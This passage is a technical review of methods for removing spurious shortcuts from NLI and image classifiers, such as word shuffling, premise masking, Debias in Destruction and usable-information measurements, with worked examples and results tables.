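- p_D(z | y) describes how often the shortcut occurs with each label. Only this factor depends on D. MNLI's crowdworkers put "not" into many of their contradictions, but other writers might not.
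- p(x | z, x*) describes how the shortcut and the task signal combine into a text, and is also the same everywhere.

Two further assumptions are that the intact text determines the task signal and that the text contains no information about the label beyond x* and z.

In such a family, the shortcut and the task signal are independent given the label. The product of experts relies on the same assumption. Real shortcuts can violate it, because a word such as "not" is sometimes part of the reason for the label.

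The ideal training set would have the same task but no link between the shortcut z and the label y. A researcher who knows the shortcut can imitate this balanced distribution by giving each training example the weight p(y) / p_train(y | z). Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of entailments and contradictions, and 90 of every 100 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each of the 10 entailments gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 50, so "not" no longer predicts the label. Among predictors with the same error on every member of the family, the one that fits the balanced distribution has the lowest.

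The denominator p_train(y | z) is a biased model. A corruption is useful if it can supply this model when nobody knows z.

### Why labelled examples are not enough

According to Theorem 1, some outside knowledge is unavoidable. For any learning algorithm, there is a family in which the balanced predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, trained on labelled examples from one member, is at most 50% accurate on some other member.

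The proof uses inputs with only two features, a left one and a right one, each equal to 1 or −1. The label is also 1 or −1, with equal probability. One feature is the task signal, which matches the label 90% of the time in every dataset. The other is the shortcut, which matches the label with a probability ρ that varies between datasets. Puli and colleagues define two families of datasets: the task signal is the left feature in the left-signal family and the right feature in the right-signal family.

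They then show that no single predictor can beat chance throughout both families. With four possible inputs and two possible answers to each, there are only 16 predictors, and they calculate each one's accuracy in the left-signal family. Only the predictor that copies the left feature beats 50% both when the shortcut always matches the label (ρ = 1) and when it never does (ρ = 0). In the right-signal family, however, the left feature is the shortcut, so this predictor is always wrong at ρ = 0.

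The proof's other step is to choose training data that could have come from either family. At ρ = 0.9, both features match the label 90% of the time, so the two families produce the same data, and more examples don't help tell them apart. The table compares three predictors that look equally good on this training data.

| Predictor | Training data (ρ = 0.9) | Left-signal family, ρ = 0 / ρ = 1 | Right-signal family, ρ = 0 / ρ = 1 |
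|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the left feature | 90% | 90% / 90% | 0% / 100% |
| Copy the right feature | 90% | 0% / 100% | 90% / 90% |
| Answer 1 if either feature is 1 | 90% | 45% / 95% | 45% / 95% |

The theorem is a worst-case result because the family can depend on the algorithm. A given algorithm may still do well on real text, where a shortcut such as the word "not" is usually easier to learn than the relation between two sentences. But a method that exploits this difference in difficulty relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the labels.

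Data from several sources can provide the missing knowledge. If a second dataset had ρ = 0.5, one feature would still match the label 90% of the time and the other only 50%, which would identify the shortcut. But the researcher must know which examples came from which source. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without this knowledge, a learner cannot in general find the stable features unless it has further information or assumptions. Even when the sources are known, finding the stable features may be impractical. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed cases in which exhaustive search can find the stable feature from a manageable amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

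Someone who knows how to destroy the task signal can also distinguish it from the shortcut. In the two-feature example, if they know that the task signal is on the left, they can blank out the left feature, and anything that still predicts the label must be the shortcut.

### The definition and the error bound

T(x, δ) denotes the corrupted text, where δ represents random choices such as the order of a shuffle. T is a semantic corruption if, in every member of the family, T(x, δ) is independent of x* given z. Someone who already knows the shortcut would learn nothing more from the corrupted text about the task signal, and therefore nothing more about the label.

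Empty text satisfies this definition, so the biased model also requires y to be independent of z given T(x, δ). This means that once the corrupted text is known, the shortcut's value doesn't help predict y. When both conditions hold, p_train(y | T) equals p_train(y | z), and a biased model trained on corrupted text is a perfect substitute for one trained on the shortcut.

Proposition 1 limits the damage when the match is imperfect. Let p_bal be the balanced distribution, and let p_T be the distribution that results from using p_train(y | T) in the weights instead of p_train(y | z). Then

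‖p_bal − p_T‖₁ ≤ m · ε.

The left side adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions over every combination of text and label. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. The right side has two terms:

- ε is the typical gap between the two biased models. It is the square root of the average of (p_train(y | T) − p_train(y | z))².
- m measures how extreme the weights can get. Its square is at least the average of 1 / p_train(y | T)², which is large if the biased model sometimes gives the correct label a very low probability. Those examples get the largest weights, so errors on them do the most harm.

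Both averages are over the balanced distribution. To prove the bound, Puli and colleagues write the difference between the weights as

1/p(y | z) − 1/p(y | T) = [p(y | T) − p(y | z)] / [p(y | z) · p(y | T)].

Changing from an average over the training data to one over the balanced distribution removes the factor p(y | z). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates 1/p(y | T), which gives m, from the gap, which gives ε.

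Applying these formulas to the two-feature example at ρ = 0.9 gives the following values.

| What the view keeps | m | ε | Bound m · ε | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shortcut | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut and task signal | 18.4 | 0.29 | 5.3 | 0.8 |

The two faulty views are equally far from the ideal, but leaving task signal in the view is the more dangerous mistake. If the view keeps everything, the weights remove the link between the label and the entire input, so the main model has nothing left to learn. If it keeps nothing, every weight is 1 and the main model trains as usual.

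The bound is also loose. In the last row it is 5.3, although the distance cannot exceed 2. Even for a nearly perfect view of this shortcut, with ε = 0.1 and m still around 7, the bound would be about 0.7.

Calculating ε requires annotated shortcuts. Training a classifier on corrupted text gives p_train(y | T), but p_train(y | z) requires the shortcut's value, z, for each example. Someone who had those values could train the biased model on them directly, without a corruption. Calculating m also requires z, because it involves averaging over the balanced distribution.

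*UNMASK* suggests a partial solution. A language model proposes candidate shortcuts as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text, and statistical tests select the candidates that are reliably associated with a label. Running this code on the training set would give values of z. A researcher could then estimate ε for those shortcuts, but not for any that the search missed.

### Two examples with no error

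The clearest case of a perfect shuffle has three coordinates. The label is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The shortcut z comes from a normal distribution with mean D·y and standard deviation 1, so its relation to the label depends on the dataset. The input contains z three times, with a minus sign in the position that the label indicates. For z = 2:

| Label | Input |
|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, 2, 2) |
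| 2 | (2, −2, 2) |
| 3 | (2, 2, −2) |

The position of the odd sign gives the label in every dataset, but z is only a shortcut because its relationship to the label changes with D. If D = 1, a z of 2 gives the three labels probabilities of 27%, 45% and 27%. If D = −1, the same z gives label 1 a probability of 97%.

Shuffling the coordinates gives one of the same three arrangements, each with probability one third, whatever the label was, so the position of the minus sign no longer depends on the label. But the coordinates still add up to 2, which is z. With D = 1, a biased model trained on shuffled inputs would give 27%, 45% and 27%, exactly the same as one trained on z itself, and ε is zero.

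Masking works in an example where the label is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, a and b, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The shortcut z is a positive number whose distribution depends on the label. The input is a pair of numbers, each of magnitude z, where a determines the sign of the left one and b the sign of the right one. If z = 0.5 and b gives a minus sign, the input is (0.5, −0.5) when the label is 1 and (−0.5, −0.5) when it is 0.

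Replacing the left number with zero produces (0, −0.5) in both cases. The sign of the remaining number reveals b, but knowing b alone gives no information about whether the two coins match. Its size is 0.5, which is z, so the view again contains the whole shortcut and no task signal.

### Applying this to sentences

Puli and colleagues argue that word order in NLI resembles the position of the minus sign. "Jon speaks but Bob does not" entails "Jon speaks". Shuffling the first sentence can produce "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which contradicts "Jon speaks". Someone who sees only the shuffled words cannot tell which sentence was the original.

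This pair is unusually favourable because the two sentences contain exactly the same words. In most NLI data, different labels go with different words, and a classifier can learn from them. The formal description of what shuffling removes does not account for this, because it requires only that the usual rule for finding the task signal give an answer unrelated to the true one when applied to shuffled input. A semantic corruption has to make every rule fail, including rules that a biased model learns specifically for shuffled text.

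Their method, n-gram shuffling, cuts each sentence into chunks of n words and puts the chunks in random order. They tried n from 1 to 4. Larger chunks preserve more of any shortcut that depends on neighbouring words, but also more of the meaning. With n = 3, the only new order for the example above is "Bob does not Jon speaks but", and a reader can still tell who speaks.

Two of the three HANS rules depend on word order, since they concern unbroken runs of words and complete phrases. Shuffling individual words destroys this information, but the loss may not matter much. McCoy and colleagues point out that the rules are nested, because every complete phrase is an unbroken run and every run consists of words from the premise. All HANS pairs therefore have word overlap, which shuffling preserves.

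Premise masking corresponds to the exclusive-or example. "Alice sat while Bob stood" entails "Alice sat" and contradicts "Bob sat", so neither hypothesis can be labeled without the premise. The comparison assumes that a hypothesis alone, like one coin, contains no task signal. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues doubt this because they believe the features a hypothesis-only model uses can include information the task requires. The word "not" in the bamboo example is one such feature.

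### Results on HANS

Puli and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with the biased views and tested it on HANS. They used the product of experts and debiased focal loss, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)², where b is the biased model's probability for the correct label, so an example with b = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01. Proposition 1 doesn't directly cover either method, because its bound is for weights of the form p(y) / p(y | T).

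| Source of the biased model | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Shuffling, n = 1 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| Shuffling, n = 2 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Shuffling, n = 3 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Shuffling, n = 4 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Premise masking | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Known shortcuts | 66.3 | 69.3 |

These accuracies are averages over four runs. Shuffling with n = 3, the setting the paper highlights, gained 3.1 points with the product of experts and 4.8 with debiased focal loss. It appears to match the known shortcuts in one column and nearly match them in the other.

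The comparison overstates how well shuffling works, however. The scores for known shortcuts come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' own experiments, in which plain training reached only 61.9%. Knowing the shortcuts raised that score by 4.4 points with the product of experts and 7.4 with debiased focal loss. Shuffling therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain with either method, rather than all of it with the product of experts or the 84% that Puli and colleagues calculate for debiased focal loss.

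Puli and colleagues also used information about HANS to choose n = 3. They compared the settings on 1,000 examples from HANS's training set, which do not appear in its test set but come from the same kinds of templates. The headline scores for known shortcuts came from default settings, but debiased focal loss reached 71.95% when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned it on HANS. Tuning on HANS is common. The experiments in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also selected models on HANS, following earlier papers.

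Tuning accounts for only part of the gain. Averaged over the four values of n, shuffling scored 66.2% with the product of experts and 67.1% with debiased focal loss, 2.6 and 3.5 points above plain training. But a researcher who didn't know the shortcut would have no HANS examples to tune on, and might have chosen n = 4, where debiased focal loss gained only 1.4 points.

Premise masking did worse because it destroys word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues show the same dependence more clearly. They trained BERT using the product of experts with a hypothesis-only model, with overlap features, and with both. They then tested it on HANS and on hard MNLI pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

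| Biased model | Hard MNLI pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Overlap features | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

The hypothesis-only model helped on the pairs that target hypothesis shortcuts and slightly lowered the HANS score. Overlap features mainly affected the HANS score.

In the FairFlow paper, Cheng and Amiri list 66.3% on HANS for a product of experts with a hypothesis-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 66.3% with overlap features and 60.4% with the hypothesis-only model. Cheng and Amiri may have listed the score under the wrong biased model, though the match may be a coincidence.

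Newer models can also follow the overlap rule when they have little training data. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailment pairs in HANS. Guiding the training with general principles about the task, another form of outside knowledge, raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, which are close to chance.

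### Negation and other test sets

Puli and colleagues also tested whether the views help against negation words. They combined the views with *Just Train Twice* (2021), a method that trains an ordinary model, then trains a new one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In their version, the first model is given corrupted text. This should make its mistakes a better guide to the shortcut, because a model given intact text also uses some of the task signal.

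Worst-group accuracy was computed over groups defined by the label and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. It was 67.9% with plain training, 71.3% with the original method, 72.1% with premise masking and 74.3% with single-word shuffling. Average accuracy was 82.4% with plain training and between 79% and 80% with the other three.

The advantage over the original method is uncertain. Puli and colleagues could not reproduce the original method's reported score of 72.6%, and premise masking and shuffling with n = 2 or 3 all score below that figure. Shuffling also had an extra setting to tune, the chunk size n, which Puli and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The ranking is also odd, because premise masking keeps every negation word in the hypothesis and should suit this shortcut at least as well as shuffling.

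The gains mostly disappear on tests that don't target one known shortcut. On ANLI's three rounds of adversarial pairs, plain training scored 23.1%, 28.2% and 29.8%, and the product of experts with n = 3 scored 24.8%, 29.2% and 30.4%. The gains in the first two rounds are statistically significant, but every score is below the 33% expected from guessing.

Another test uses pairs in which people edited the premise or the hypothesis to change the label. Plain training averaged 68.8%, and the product of experts with n = 3 scored 68.4%. Debiased focal loss with n = 3, which did very well on HANS, fell to 65.5%. One possible reason is that three-word chunks retain some task signal, so debiased focal loss gives very little weight to examples the main model should learn from. Debiased focal loss scored 69.3% with premise masking, so the loss function alone doesn't explain the drop.

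Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a corruption applied blindly may keep task signal or destroy the shortcut, and they propose to guard against this by choosing the corruption on validation data. In their experiments, the validation data always contained information about the shortcut: HANS examples for word overlap, annotated groups for negation, and background labels for some image experiments. The main model's training data had no such annotations, but the procedure as a whole still depended on knowing which shortcut to look for.

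### What the image experiments add

The best evidence that a corruption can isolate a shortcut comes from Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds on different backgrounds. In Puli and colleagues' main experiment, 90% of the training pictures had a matching background, such as a water bird on water, and the test set reversed this relation. They trained the main model with the weights p(y) / p(y | T), as in Proposition 1. Plain training scored 68.0%, and training with weights from the known background scored 87.2%. Weights from pictures cut into small squares and shuffled gave 86.9%, as did weights from pictures with the centre masked.

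Adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel was meant as a control, but it raised accuracy to 82.0%, almost three quarters of the way to the known-background score. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the background covering nearly all of the picture, while the bird occupies only a few neighbouring parts. A model can average over many noisy patches to recover the background, but the noise obscures the smaller bird. On this account, noise is itself a fairly good semantic corruption for Waterbirds. With Just Train Twice, on a slightly different version of the data, noise did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 72.0% for plain training.

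They also measured how much task signal the shuffled pictures retained, using a version of the dataset in which the background didn't predict the type of bird, so a classifier had to use the bird. Accuracy was 86% on intact pictures and 58% after shuffling 14-by-14-pixel squares, compared with 50% for guessing. On the original data, biased models still reached at least 85% accuracy from the shuffled pictures, so they must have relied mostly on the background. When the biased model was given intact pictures instead, the main model's accuracy stayed below 70%.

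Puli and colleagues did not run this check on text. It would require NLI pairs in which negation, word overlap and any other shortcut occur equally often with every label. Training a classifier on shuffled versions of those pairs would show how much of the task signal remains in the words without their order.

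## Debias in Destruction, which shuffles words to train the biased model

*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Debias in Destruction (DiD), an addition to existing debiasing methods, for both images and text. Many of these methods train a biased model on ordinary data, assuming it will learn the shortcuts first, and then give the main model extra training on examples the biased model gets wrong. DiD trains the biased model on shuffled text instead and leaves the rest unchanged.

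Puli and colleagues had already tried nearly the same thing by giving corrupted text to the first model in *Just Train Twice*. Kuang and colleagues add that an ordinarily trained biased model can do harm because most examples in real datasets may contain no shortcut, and the model learns the task from them. In their text experiments with BERT, shuffling improved *Just Train Twice* on two datasets, though on one of them, MNLI, the result was still slightly worse than ordinary training.

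### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

Bias magnitude describes a single feature, such as the presence of a negation word. It compares how common each label y is overall with how common it is among examples that have the feature a:

magnitude(a) = Σ_y P(y) · ln [ P(y) / P(y | a) ].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it is zero if the feature gives no information about the label. Bias prevalence describes the whole dataset. It is the share of examples that have a feature with a magnitude above some threshold θ:

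prevalence = Σ P(a), summed over every a with magnitude(a) > θ.

Suppose the three NLI labels are equally common and 7% of hypotheses contain a negation word. Of those, 80% are contradictions, 10% are entailments and 10% are neutral. The presence of a negation word then has a magnitude of 0.51. In the remaining 93% of pairs, contradictions make up about 30% and the other labels 35% each, so its absence has a magnitude of only 0.003. With θ = 0.1, the prevalence is 0.07. The label shares are invented, but 7% is roughly right for MNLI, judging by the group statistics in *Just Train Twice*.

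Kuang and colleagues use these measures to sort examples into three kinds:

- A **bias-aligned** example has a biased feature and the label that usually goes with it, such as a contradiction containing "never".
- A **bias-conflicting** example has the feature but a different label, such as an entailment containing "never".
- A **bias-neutral** example has no biased feature.

Earlier work had mostly ignored neutral examples because the usual benchmarks contain none. Every Waterbirds picture, for instance, has a land or water background, and both backgrounds predict the label, so the prevalence is 1. At θ = 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large photo collection, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a set of reoffending predictions. But in CelebA, also a real-world dataset, made up of celebrity photos, gender and heavy makeup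 are related in much the same way as the features in the benchmarks.

A rare shortcut should have low prevalence, because its absence changes the probability of its label very little. If a feature occurs in a share s of examples and raises the probability of its label by ρ, its absence lowers that probability by only ρ · s/(1 − s). In the negation example, the word raises the probability of contradiction by 47 percentage points, but its absence lowers it by only 3.5. Kuang and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the presence and absence of a feature can both predict the label almost perfectly only if the feature is about as common as its label.

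Many researchers still work with the high-prevalence case. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) counts a correlation as a bias only if it covers most of a class's examples. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) also considers only datasets in which most examples of each class share a shortcut. Negation in the example above would not qualify, since only 17% of contradictions contain a negation word.

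However, an example is neutral only with respect to the shortcuts someone has listed. In the usual MNLI groups, only four words count as negation: "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". The hypothesis that the bamboo seller is "not taking money" is therefore treated as having no shortcut. Other supposedly neutral pairs may have complete word overlap or contain a word typical of entailments. The true share of neutral examples in MNLI is therefore lower than 93%, and nobody can calculate it without a full list of shortcuts.

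### Why neutral examples lose weight

The problem is easiest to see in Learning from Failure, a method that Junhyun Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains a biased model and a main model together, and multiplies each example's loss in the main model's training by

W = L_b / (L_b + L_m),

where L_b is the biased model's loss on the example and L_m is the main model's. If the biased model finds an example much easier than the main model does, the weight is close to zero.

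Down-weighting easy examples is right for aligned examples, which are easy for the biased model because of the shortcut. If nearly all the training data is aligned, learning anything else does little to lower the biased model's loss. But if most examples are neutral, the model can lower its loss on them only by learning the task. Those examples then become easy and are down-weighted too, even though they are the best ones for learning the task without interference from the shortcut.

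Learning from Failure may strengthen this effect. It trains the biased model with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q, which gives more weight to examples the biased model already predicts well. The weight depends only on p, so it is the same whether the model reaches that probability from the word "never" or from the meaning of the sentences.

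For example, if the biased model has a loss of 0.1 on a neutral pair and the main model has a loss of 0.5, the pair's weight is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. If corrupting the text raises the biased model's loss to 1.0, the weight becomes 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. A loss of 1.0 is close to the 1.10 that a model would get by giving the three labels equal probability.

The next table adds an aligned pair and a conflicting pair and keeps the main model's loss at 0.5. For these two pairs, the losses on shuffled text are what a model would have if it predicted from only the 80% and 10% figures for negation words. The losses on intact text are invented.

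| Example | Biased model's loss, intact text | Weight | Biased model's loss, shuffled text | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 0.82 |

The neutral pair has the same weight as the aligned pair when the text is intact, but its weight is much closer to the conflicting pair's when the text is shuffled.

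Kuang and colleagues tested this explanation on Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They varied how many of the ten background colours predicted a digit. Each predictive colour went with its digit 98% of the time. The scores are average accuracies on a balanced test set.

| Predictive colours | Plain training | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure with DiD |
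|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| One | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

Learning from Failure helped when every colour was predictive, but lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in the other two cases. DiD recovered nearly all of that loss. With one predictive colour, it also raised accuracy on conflicting examples to 90.5%, from 85.2% with plain training. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that DiD raised those of neutral examples, as their explanation predicts.

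Other scores of example difficulty can also conflate the shortcut with the task. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that widely used scores depend largely on shortcut features and give little information about how hard the task features are to learn. They instead score the two kinds of difficulty separately, without corrupting the input.

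### Shuffling only the biased model's input

DiD changes one term in the training procedure. If T is the corruption, M_b the biased model and y the correct label, the biased model's loss becomes

L_b = loss( M_b(T(x)), y ).

The main model still trains on the intact text x, and the corruption affects it only through the weights. Unlike FairFlow, DiD does not train the main model to make undecided predictions on shuffled words.

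For text, T shuffles the words within the sentences. Kuang and colleagues justify this by assuming that, in both of their text datasets, the task signal lies in the meaning of the sentences, which depends on word order, while the shortcuts are individual words whose position doesn't matter. They consider this difference common in language tasks. Their assumption is an informal version of the condition that Puli and colleagues set for a semantic corruption.

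For most of the image datasets, T cuts each picture into squares and shuffles them to destroy the shape of the object. This wouldn't work on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, because shuffling would leave the colour intact. Kuang and colleagues turned those pictures grey instead.

### Just Train Twice

The text experiments combine DiD with *Just Train Twice*, which doesn't use the weight formula above. Just Train Twice trains its first model only briefly and collects the examples that model gets wrong into an error set. It then trains a second model on data that includes each of those examples several times.

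The method's developers trained the first model for two passes through the data, then repeated each misclassified example six times. They used these settings for both MNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. DiD trains the first model on shuffled text.

The developers' statistics for MNLI support Kuang and colleagues' diagnosis. They imply that the error set contained about 30% of the training pairs. It included 67% of the neutral pairs with a negation word but only about 6% of the contradictions with one, so the first model did rely on negation. But the model also correctly classified between 59% and 78% of the pairs without a negation word, depending on the label. Those correctly classified pairs count only once in the final training, like most of the aligned pairs. If shuffling reduced the first model to guessing on all pairs without a negation word,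 it would get two thirds of them wrong, and their average weight would rise from about 2.6 to 4.3.

*Just Train Twice* needs no shortcut annotations in the training data, but its developers used annotated groups in the validation data to choose its settings. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below the 72.6% and 47.2% that plain training achieved. Kuang and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers, so their experiments still benefit indirectly from knowledge of the shortcuts.

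### Results on MNLI and CivilComments

Kuang and colleagues report averages over three runs but do not give the spread for the text datasets. Group DRO, the last method in the table, uses group labels during training to minimise the loss on the worst group.

| Method | MNLI average | MNLI worst group | CivilComments average | CivilComments worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.10 | 76.41 | 92.06 | 50.87 |
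| *Just Train Twice* | 80.51 | 73.02 | 91.25 | 59.49 |
| *Just Train Twice* with DiD | 81.57 | 75.73 | 91.63 | 65.90 |
| Group DRO | 82.11 | 78.67 | 83.92 | 80.20 |

On MNLI, adding DiD to *Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy from 73.02% to 75.73%. Plain training reached 76.41%, so it would have been the better choice for anyone concerned about negation words. DiD recovered most of the accuracy that *Just Train Twice* had lost, much as it did for Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST.

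The gain is similar in size to the one in Puli and colleagues' experiment, where single-word shuffling improved *Just Train Twice* by 3.0 points. But plain training scored only 67.9% in that experiment, well below both versions of the method. The two papers differ mainly on plain training's worst-group accuracy, by 8.5 points. Shuffling appears to help *Just Train Twice* in both papers, but whether the combination is worth using depends on how well plain training does, which is still unsettled.

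DiD produced a larger gain on CivilComments, where the shortcuts are mentions of eight demographic identities, such as "Muslim" or "female", that occur more often with one label than the other. Worst-group accuracy rose by 6.41 points, from 59.49% to 65.90%, compared with 50.87% for plain training and 80.20% for group DRO. The original experiments with *Just Train Twice* again gave different figures: 57.4% for plain training, 69.3% for the method without shuffling and 69.9% for group DRO.

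This gain probably doesn't come from correcting the identity shortcut. In the original experiments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic comments were almost absent. The first model had apparently labeled nearly every comment non-toxic, so repeating its errors meant repeating the toxic comments, the rarer class. The method's developers note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

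DiD could improve worst-group accuracy in the same way. A model that learns less from shuffled comments will predict the more common label more often, so its error set will contain more of the toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy would then rise whether or not the first model had learned the identity words. Kuang and colleagues did not compare DiD with label balancing, which would have tested this explanation.

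### Where the assumption fails

Shuffling removes shortcuts that depend on word order, such as the unbroken runs of words that HANS tests. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* lists these runs among MNLI's biased features, along with word overlap and negation words. A biased model trained on shuffled text can detect such a shortcut only through other features that occur with it, such as overlap. If there are none, the biased model has about the same loss on aligned, conflicting and neutral examples, so the weights no longer target the shortcut.

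Correcting for single words doesn't necessarily correct for word pairs either. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2024) reweighted training data to reduce thousands of correlations between features and labels. The trained models still showed the corresponding biases, and the bias grew worse for bigrams (pairs of adjacent words). The experiment did not use shuffling, but it suggests that weights based on individual words could leave order-dependent shortcuts in place or strengthen them.

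The assumption also fails when single words are the evidence for the label. An insult is often enough to make a comment toxic, and shuffling leaves it in the comment. A biased model can then learn the task from shuffled text, so its loss on neutral examples stays low and those examples lose weight as before. Kuang and colleagues make the assumption for two datasets, including CivilComments, where many toxic comments probably contain such words. NLI has similar cases, such as the shuffled bamboo pair.

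Kuang and colleagues suggest that DiD's gains depend on how thoroughly the corruption destroys the task signal. With one predictive feature, DiD improved Learning from Failure by 25.8 points on Colored MNIST but only 8.9 on Corrupted CIFAR10, a set of object pictures whose shortcut is a type of image damage, such as blur. They point out that only shape identifies a digit, whereas texture and colour also help identify an object and survive when its parts are shuffled. Even with DiD, Learning from Failure scored 63.1% on Corrupted CIFAR10, below plain training's 65.1%. By the same reasoning, shuffling should help less with text in which individual words reveal much of the answer.

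But more thorough destruction is not always better. The 8.9-point gain came from shuffling squares of 8 by 8 pixels. Shuffling individual pixels destroys shape more completely, but it improved average accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 54.2% to 55.4%. Pixel shuffling probably also destroyed the shortcut, blur, which is visible only in how neighbouring pixels relate. Squares of 2, 4 or 16 pixels a side did no better, scoring between 53.7% and 55.4%, so most of the gain depended on choosing the right size.

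## What word shuffling leaves behind

Shuffling the words of SNLI's sentence pairs removes only about 6% of the information that BERT can use to predict their labels. This may be because SNLI has many single-word artefacts, or because the words are fair evidence for the label even when out of order. Whether a model should be undecided on shuffled text depends on which explanation is right.

Researchers have used two kinds of shuffling experiment, which measure different things. In a retraining experiment, they train a model on shuffled text and test it on more shuffled text. This measures a property of the dataset, because the model has a chance to learn whatever can be predicted from the words without their order. In a permutation test, they give shuffled text to a model trained on ordinary text. The result is specific to that model and includes the effect of distribution shift, since the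 model may fail because shuffled text is unfamiliar, even if the words contain the answer.

### Usable information

Accuracy is an awkward measure of how much a text reveals about its label, because it depends on how common each label is and ignores the model's confidence. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, ignores limits on computing power. Encrypting every sentence in a dataset would leave it unchanged, since the code could in principle be broken, even though BERT could no longer predict the labels. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) therefore uses a measure that Xu and colleagues defined in 2019, usable information, which is the number of bits about the label that a given family of models can extract from the input.

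Call the family V. For BERT, it contains every classifier that fine-tuning could produce. If f is one of these classifiers, f[x](y) is the probability it gives to label y for the text x, and f[∅](y) is the probability it gives to y for an empty text. Then

H_V(Y) = min E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ],

H_V(Y | X) = min E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ],

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where each minimum is over all the classifiers in V. The first quantity is the uncertainty about the label without the text, the second is the uncertainty that remains with it, and their difference is the usable information.

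The pointwise version applies the same subtraction to a single example:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Estimating it takes two models:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model, g′, on the training texts and their labels.
2. Fine-tune another copy, g, on the same labels with every text replaced by an empty string, so that it learns only how common each label is.
3. Calculate the PVI of each held-out example. The average is the estimate of the usable information.

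In SNLI, g gives each label a probability of about one third, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If g′ gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for the bamboo pair, 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain and the PVI is 1.43. If g′ gives it only 0.10, the PVI is −1.74, because the text made the prediction worse than a guess. In the datasets that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, incorrect predictions started to appear when the PVI fell below about 0.5 bits.

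Measuring a corrupted view means repeating steps 1 and 3 with the corruption applied to both the training and held-out texts. The result depends somewhat on when training stops. By the tenth pass through SNLI, the estimates had fallen to their lowest point while accuracy was only slightly below its peak, because overfitting lowers a model's confidence in correct answers before it causes wrong ones.

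### What the words of SNLI contain

The table shows the average PVI with BERT-base for each class of SNLI pairs. The overlap view keeps the words the premise and hypothesis share and replaces each remaining word with a mask symbol. The last two columns are calculated from the class figures, assuming the classes are equally common.

| View | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average | Share of original |
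|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.187 | 100% |
| Shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.113 | 94% |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.570 | 48% |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Overlap | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.297 | 25% |

Shuffling keeps between 92% and 95% of the usable information in every class. The geometric mean probability of the correct label falls from 76% to 72%, compared with 49% for the hypothesis alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, BART-base and the smallest GPT-2, and the words without their order provided most of the usable information for those models too.

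The premise alone is useless. This is further evidence against Cheng and Amiri's suggestion about artefacts in MNLI's premises, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses of both datasets in the same way.

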